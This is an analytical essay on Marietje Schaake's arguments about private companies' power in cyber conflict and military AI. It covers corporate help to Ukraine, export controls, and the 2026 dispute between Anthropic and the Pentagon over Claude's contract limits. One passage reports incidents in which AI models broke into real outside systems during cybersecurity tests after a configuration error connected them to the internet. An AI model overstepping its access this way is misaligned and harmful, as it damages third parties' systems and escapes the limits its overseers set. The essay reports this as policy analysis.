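Companies had substantial business motives for helping Ukraine. Microsoft had agreed in 2020 to invest $500 million in the country, including in two data centers, and Google had opened its second research center there the same year. Companies that defended Ukrainian networks also learned how Russian hackers work, and one executive called this access "a gold mine". Schroeder cites a separate 2024 Center for Security and Emerging Technology study of eighteen American companies that gave direct help on the battlefield or kept essential services running. None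 had significant economic links to Russia.

This suggests that a country should be careful about counting on such help. An executive told Schroeder that Ukraine was "the easiest of all scenarios" for a company that wanted to assist. The same considerations could lead a company to stay out of a war that divided its customers, or one against a country where it earned a lot of money. Companies also told Schroeder that they could not keep helping indefinitely without government support.

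Schroeder's evidence is good on how companies describe their motives but weaker on what those motives were. Executives have reason to cite morality over profit, and most spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot check their accounts against company records. She interviewed people from companies that were active in Ukraine, which makes it hard to know what kept others away. Her study also covers only one war and can't establish how much the help achieved. Dozens of company representatives said they didn't know whether it had worked.

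Schroeder concludes that companies had come to resemble actors in the war, at times approaching states in importance. The move to the cloud supports the claim about importance, but it does not show a company taking a decision away from a state, because Ukraine's parliament changed the law and its government wanted the service. Google's handling of its maps is closer to what Schaake has in mind. After researchers reportedly used live traffic data to detect the Russian advance, Google switched off the traffic display in Ukraine so that nobody could use it to plan military operations. An internal task force largely coordinated this and similar decisions. The choice was probably sensible, but it meant that a company's staff decided a matter of military intelligence during a war.

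The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned private companies involved in cyber conflict that their employees might count as taking a direct part in hostilities, and that the companies themselves might become lawful military targets. Executives asked Western governments and international bodies for a clearer line between civilian and military work, but Russia decides for itself what to attack.

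Schaake notes that the United States, as part of NATO, ruled out sending troops to Ukraine but continued its cyber operations. Her example involves a similar lack of clarity. Everyone would have considered the United States a party to the war if it had sent soldiers, but states have not agreed on when a cyber operation makes a country a party. A government can therefore act online without the public debate that a deployment would bring. One could object to her call for equal rules because a cyber operation puts fewer lives at risk, but while that would justify a lighter procedure, it would hardly justify having none. Her example concerns a state's conduct, so it shows only that companies work in a field where governments have also left the rules vague.

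### What Schaake proposed in 2020

Schaake's remedies in "The Lawless Realm" fall mostly on governments:

- **Export controls and licensing.** Governments should license the trade in surveillance and hacking tools, and restrict exports to adversaries and repressive regimes.
- **Liability.** Companies should face steep fines, criminal liability or product bans for harmful uses, and those that serve dictatorships should lose government contracts.
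- **Limits on changing sides.** Intelligence officers should not be able to leave public service and go straight into building commercial hacking systems.
- **Oversight.** Legislatures should supervise both offensive and defensive cyber operations, in confidential sessions if necessary.
- **Agreed norms.** States should settle what level of cyberattack amounts to an act of war and what response is appropriate.

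Export controls suit cases like AREA, which shipped a product from an EU country to a repressive government. They are less useful against DarkMatter, which hired people for their skills. The limits on former intelligence officers would do more in that case. The weakness of licensing is that it depends on how strict the issuing government is. Israel licensed NSO's exports, and Pegasus still reached governments that used it against journalists.

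Schaake also wrote that covert hacking should not count as a legitimate commercial service. This is hard to reconcile with her call for licensing, since a license makes a service legitimate. The American program of 2026 goes further in the direction she opposed by allowing approved companies to hack covertly under government control. It includes some of what she asked for, such as contracts with penalties and a named official responsible for each decision, but it lacks the legislative oversight she demanded.

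Agreed norms would help most with escalation but are the hardest to obtain, because states that benefit from vague rules have little reason to clarify them. Schaake's example suggests the United States is one of these states.

### Speed, knowledge and the right to decide

One objection to Schaake is that companies do this work better than governments. They see attacks on their own systems first, and they can respond before officials have worked out whom to contact. Schroeder found that speed was the most effective part of the industry's help to Ukraine, and that governments were much slower to organize theirs. Shah and Harding fear that the American program could miss opportunities while companies wait for approval. Schaake concedes that governments depend on companies for knowledge.

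Schaake implies, more than she states, that the capacity to act does not give a company a mandate to act. A company may be able to break into a foreign server without having any right to do so, just as a skilled private army would have no right to start a war. This seems correct as an answer to who should decide, because being faster does not make a company answerable to the people who would suffer from its mistakes.

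But the distinction doesn't settle what a government with the authority to act should do when it cannot act in time. Ukraine's parliament solved this problem by changing the law to give companies permission in advance, and the companies then moved quickly. Advance permission works well for defense, where a company protects systems with their owner's consent. It is riskier for attacks, because the most important facts, such as who owns a particular server, become known only case by case. Waiting for approval before an attack is therefore justified, even if some criminals escape.

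Authority is also of limited use to officials who cannot check what a company tells them. Hamilton had the power to punish NSO in October 2026, but Meta withheld the details she needed to judge whether NSO had broken her order. The directors of the American hacking program could have the same problem with every proposal they receive. Schaake's 2020 essay offers a partial remedy, requiring companies to give meaningful access to information, but governments would also need staff who can understand it.

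## Who should control powerful AI systems

Officials who cannot check what a company tells them have the same problem with advanced AI, and it is often worse. Schaake points out that opaque and changing products are hard to regulate. A developer can retrain an AI model the week after a test, whereas a bridge stays much the same after an inspection. Even the developer's own engineers often can't explain why the model produced a particular answer.

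Schaake also worries about who will use AI. Early in Trump's second term, she told Rosen in *Q&A with Marietje Schaake on the Tech Coup and Trump* that AI is "a potent instrument for the abuse of power". She added that the line between authoritarian regimes and democratically led states was blurring, so she does not assume AI is safe in an elected government's hands. In November 2026 she told Ortega (2026) in *La IA pone en riesgo las democracias tal y como las conocemos* that AI puts democracies as we know them at risk.

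Rosen asked whether developers could build democratic principles into the technology itself. Schaake objected that this gives more power to companies that already have plenty, and allows "the teacher to grade its own homework". She also said questions about fairness and harm are political. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to help with surveillance. People will disagree about whether searching public posts for threats counts as surveillance, and someone has to decide. If the developer decides, its answer applies to every user, and few outsiders will know how it reached that answer.

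Developers can't avoid all such choices, because no law could specify how a model should respond in every case. Schaake's work suggests she accepts this. She chaired the working group on developers' internal risk management for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code companies can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Under this approach, internal governance seems acceptable if a public authority sets the requirements and can check the results.

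Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers may soon face their first test. Between July and September, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), judged the models' behavior reckless and found no attempt at concealment.

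Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this. But it ran the tests and then assessed the failures itself, which is the arrangement Schaake criticizes. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on December 4. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the EU's new powers do not apply to the stage of development at which the break-ins happened.

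### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic has also been at the center of a dispute over military AI. It began supplying Claude to American defense and intelligence agencies in November 2024, and the Pentagon awarded it a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to DW's *Pentagon pressures Anthropic in escalating AI showdown* (2026). Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026) reports that Claude was the first of the most advanced models to run on the government's classified networks. The Wall Street Journal reported that the US military used Claude in the 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, though neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon commented.

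Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", in the words of a later court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. People familiar with the meeting told DW that Hegseth threatened to cut Anthropic out of the Pentagon's supply chain, or to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it prioritize government orders. Anthropic refused on February 26.

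Amodei conceded the principle that Schaake cares about most. He wrote that "the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions", using the administration's name for the Defense Department. He said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and wanted only two exceptions, for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The company argued that AI was not yet reliable enough to attack targets without human intervention, and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. Amodei also pointed out that American agencies can lawfully buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing, which AI could assemble into a picture of someone's life, so a promise to stay within the law would not have met his concern.

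The Pentagon's spokesman said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier setting the limit. Emil Michael, the official responsible for the department's technology, said Amodei "wants nothing more than to try to personally control the US military". Schaake says something similar about Musk and Starlink, but Michael was speaking for a government that was demanding more freedom for itself.

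Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3, a label the government typically reserves for foreign adversaries. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued, and two courts heard the dispute because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with the company.

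On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2-1. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim that had persuaded Lin.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request still appeared to be pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to it. He noted that the full court had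 reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon could therefore still keep Claude out of its systems going into December.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified work just as Anthropic's deadline passed. It said that the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, and that the contract reflected limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. These limits sounded much like Anthropic's. The main difference was that OpenAI tied them largely to existing law and policy, and the government can change its policy. OpenAI also said it would keep control of the safety software around its models, so the company still has some influence over what the military can do with them.

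### State control and democratic control

None of the judgments about the dispute in this section are Schaake's. Her closest comment came a year earlier, when Rosen quoted Amodei's question about whether AI would empower democracy or autocracy. Schaake said she hoped the warning meant that he and other chief executives would work harder to stop their tools from "breaking open societies". She did not say that a company should enforce limits against its own government.

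By Schaake's argument, Anthropic lacks the mandate to decide how a country fights, because voters cannot dismiss Amodei. Even if both of his limits are wise, her reply to Zingales still applies, because the public has no direct way to reverse a company's decision. A different chief executive might use the same freedom to impose limits that most people would find absurd.

But Anthropic's actions were much less intrusive than what Reuters says Musk did at Kherson. Anthropic wrote its limits into its terms in advance, where the government could see them, and there is no report that it switched off Claude during an operation. The government could also buy from someone else. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By September it expected to finish moving its classified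 work within weeks, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Anthropic has some power over a customer that can replace it in about seven months, but much less than SpaceX has over Ukraine.

xAI complicates this. SpaceX has owned it since February 2026, as International Business Times UK noted in November, so one company now runs Starlink and develops the Grok models. If the Pentagon replaced Claude with Grok, it would depend less on Anthropic and more on a company that already provides its satellite communications.

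Where the law sets no limits, replacing Anthropic's limits with "any lawful use" moves decisions about how its AI is used from Anthropic's executives to Hegseth and his officials, not to the public. Congress has not made most of the relevant decisions, though the term appears to leave them to legislators. The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

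They do have a better claim to make it. An elected president chose Hegseth, the Senate confirmed him, and Congress can cut his budget. But democratic control also requires that people outside the department can find out what it is doing and stop it, and much military use of AI is classified. Seventeen former national security officials wrote in a brief supporting Anthropic's petition that the Pentagon had not explained why it should have a capacity for mass domestic surveillance, or how it could use one lawfully, according to Vincent. They also called the designation a pretext, because the Pentagon announced the penalty on social media before preparing any formal justification. The signatories served under both parties, but the best known, including Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, worked for Democratic presidents.

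The designation matters more here than the new contract term. A government that changes supplier is making an ordinary purchasing decision, and Schaake's argument gives little reason to object to that. But punishing the old supplier discourages every other company from refusing the government. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

Congress could settle the underlying question, and it has begun to try. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). In July, the Arms Control Association reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The Center for American Progress urges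 lawmakers to include robust limits in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought, and voters could hold elected officials responsible for it. Until one exists, a company's open refusal to sell for certain purposes is better than no limit, though it is a poor substitute for a law.

### American companies as instruments of Washington

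Foreign governments that buy American AI have a further problem. In her January 2026 Financial Times column, *Tech sovereignty should not be a subscription model*, Schaake (2026) writes that American technology companies are answerable to American courts and are "increasingly treated as instruments of American politics". Her best-known examples are of companies taking over decisions from governments, but she also sees governments using companies.

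Schaake criticizes the "sovereign" cloud services that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell in Europe, with promises to keep data there and give customers operational control. She argues that where data is stored doesn't determine who can demand it. The US Cloud Act lets American authorities force American companies to hand over data stored anywhere, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act gives the intelligence services further access. She also mentions Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who lost essential digital services after the United States imposed sanctions on him. A takeover can create similar risks. In November 2025 the American company Kyndryl announced that it would buy Solvinity, the Dutch firm that hosts the system citizens use to identify themselves for taxes and social security.

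For Schaake, digital sovereignty means ownership, control and the capacity to decide "free from external coercion". By that standard, a European army that used Claude or an OpenAI model would depend on both the developer and the US government, but its contract could bind only the developer. An American company might keep every promise it made to a European ministry until its own government ordered it to do otherwise, as Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests. The October 2026 cap on Starshield may have been an example, if the order came from the White House.

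"Instruments" is still too strong a word for technology companies in general. Anthropic refused a demand from its government and sued. Companies also use the government for their own ends. Schaake told Rosen that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had asked Trump to treat EU competition fines as a trade barrier. A foreign customer needs to know how much government pressure a company can withstand, and the designation has made resistance look expensive.

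### Schaake's remedies in a military AI contract

Schaake told Rosen that regulation alone cannot prevent every harm and that governments often neglect enforcement. *The Tech Coup* therefore also proposes changes to how governments buy and assess technology. None of these changes is specific to military AI, but each would fairly clearly apply to it.

The public accountability extension would make a firm that does a government's work as accountable as the government itself. If the Pentagon used a model to sort intercepted messages or rank possible targets, the developer would have to keep records of the model's outputs and every update, show them to investigators and answer questions from Congress. This would help most after a mistaken strike, when the Pentagon and the developer would each have reason to blame the other. But armed forces keep many secrets, so holding a company to the same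 standard would not make it very accountable. The extension also applies to work a company performs, so it would not cover Anthropic's dispute, which was about work the company refused.

Procurement conditions would reach further. Schaake told Project Syndicate that the standards in government contracts shape markets, and cited the American decision to stop using commercial spyware as one that "drew a moral line". A contract for military AI could require:

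- notice before the developer changes the model;
- uninterrupted service during an operation;
- tests by someone other than the developer or the department;
- a named officer's approval before any attack.

The first two conditions would address Katsas's concern about sudden shutdowns more directly than a right to any lawful use, since a model can fail even when its contract permits every lawful use. However, Hegseth's term was also a procurement condition, and it changed what AI companies were willing to offer. Because buying power serves whoever drafts the contract, Schaake's remedy needs a legislature to set minimum terms that a defense secretary can't waive.

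Legislators would need help with that, and Schaake wants them to have independent technology experts, much as they have legal advisers. In their dispute, Anthropic says that AI is too unreliable for autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon says that Anthropic's restrictions could make operations fail. Tests could help settle both claims, but each side has an interest in the result, so experts working for Congress could run them instead if they had security clearances and access to the models. Elected representatives would still have to decide how many mistaken attacks are acceptable.

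The precautionary principle says that a government should hold back a technology that might do serious harm until there is good evidence that it is safe enough. Applied to a military contract, it would forbid using a model to choose and attack targets on its own until tests showed that the model could reliably tell soldiers from civilians. This rule would resemble Anthropic's limit, except that lawmakers would impose it and could lift it.

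Both sides can appeal to caution here. The Pentagon argued for removing Claude because of a failure that might happen, and a country that waits for proof may face an enemy that has already acted. The principle doesn't help determine which risk is greater. It gives clearer guidance on domestic mass surveillance, because the people at risk are the citizens the government is supposed to protect and a delay would rarely lead to a lost battle.

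### Making companies themselves democratic

Schaake wants democratic institutions to control companies from outside, while the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras wants to change who governs them internally. Ferreras argues that a large firm is a political body that rules its workers without their consent. She would give it two chambers, one elected by investors and one by employees, and require a majority in both for major decisions.

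Employees have sometimes influenced military AI without such a chamber. In 2018 thousands of Google workers protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Under Ferreras's system, Anthropic's staff could have voted on whether to accept Hegseth's terms. They would have known the technology well, and Amodei would have had less personal power.

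A vote by Anthropic's employees would not have supplied the mandate that Schaake says is missing, because the people whom a government might watch or bomb do not work there. A company could add seats for the public, but someone would have to decide who counts as the public. For an AI model in military use, that could include American voters and the inhabitants of any country where the model helped to choose targets. Schaake asked Rosen a similar question about rules for technology: "who is at the table to make rules?" An elected legislature is an imperfect answer because it leaves out foreigners, but it can at least bind every company at once. Ferreras's proposal would be more useful for the many decisions that no legislature will reach, such as which research a developer pursues or how candidly it reports a failed test.
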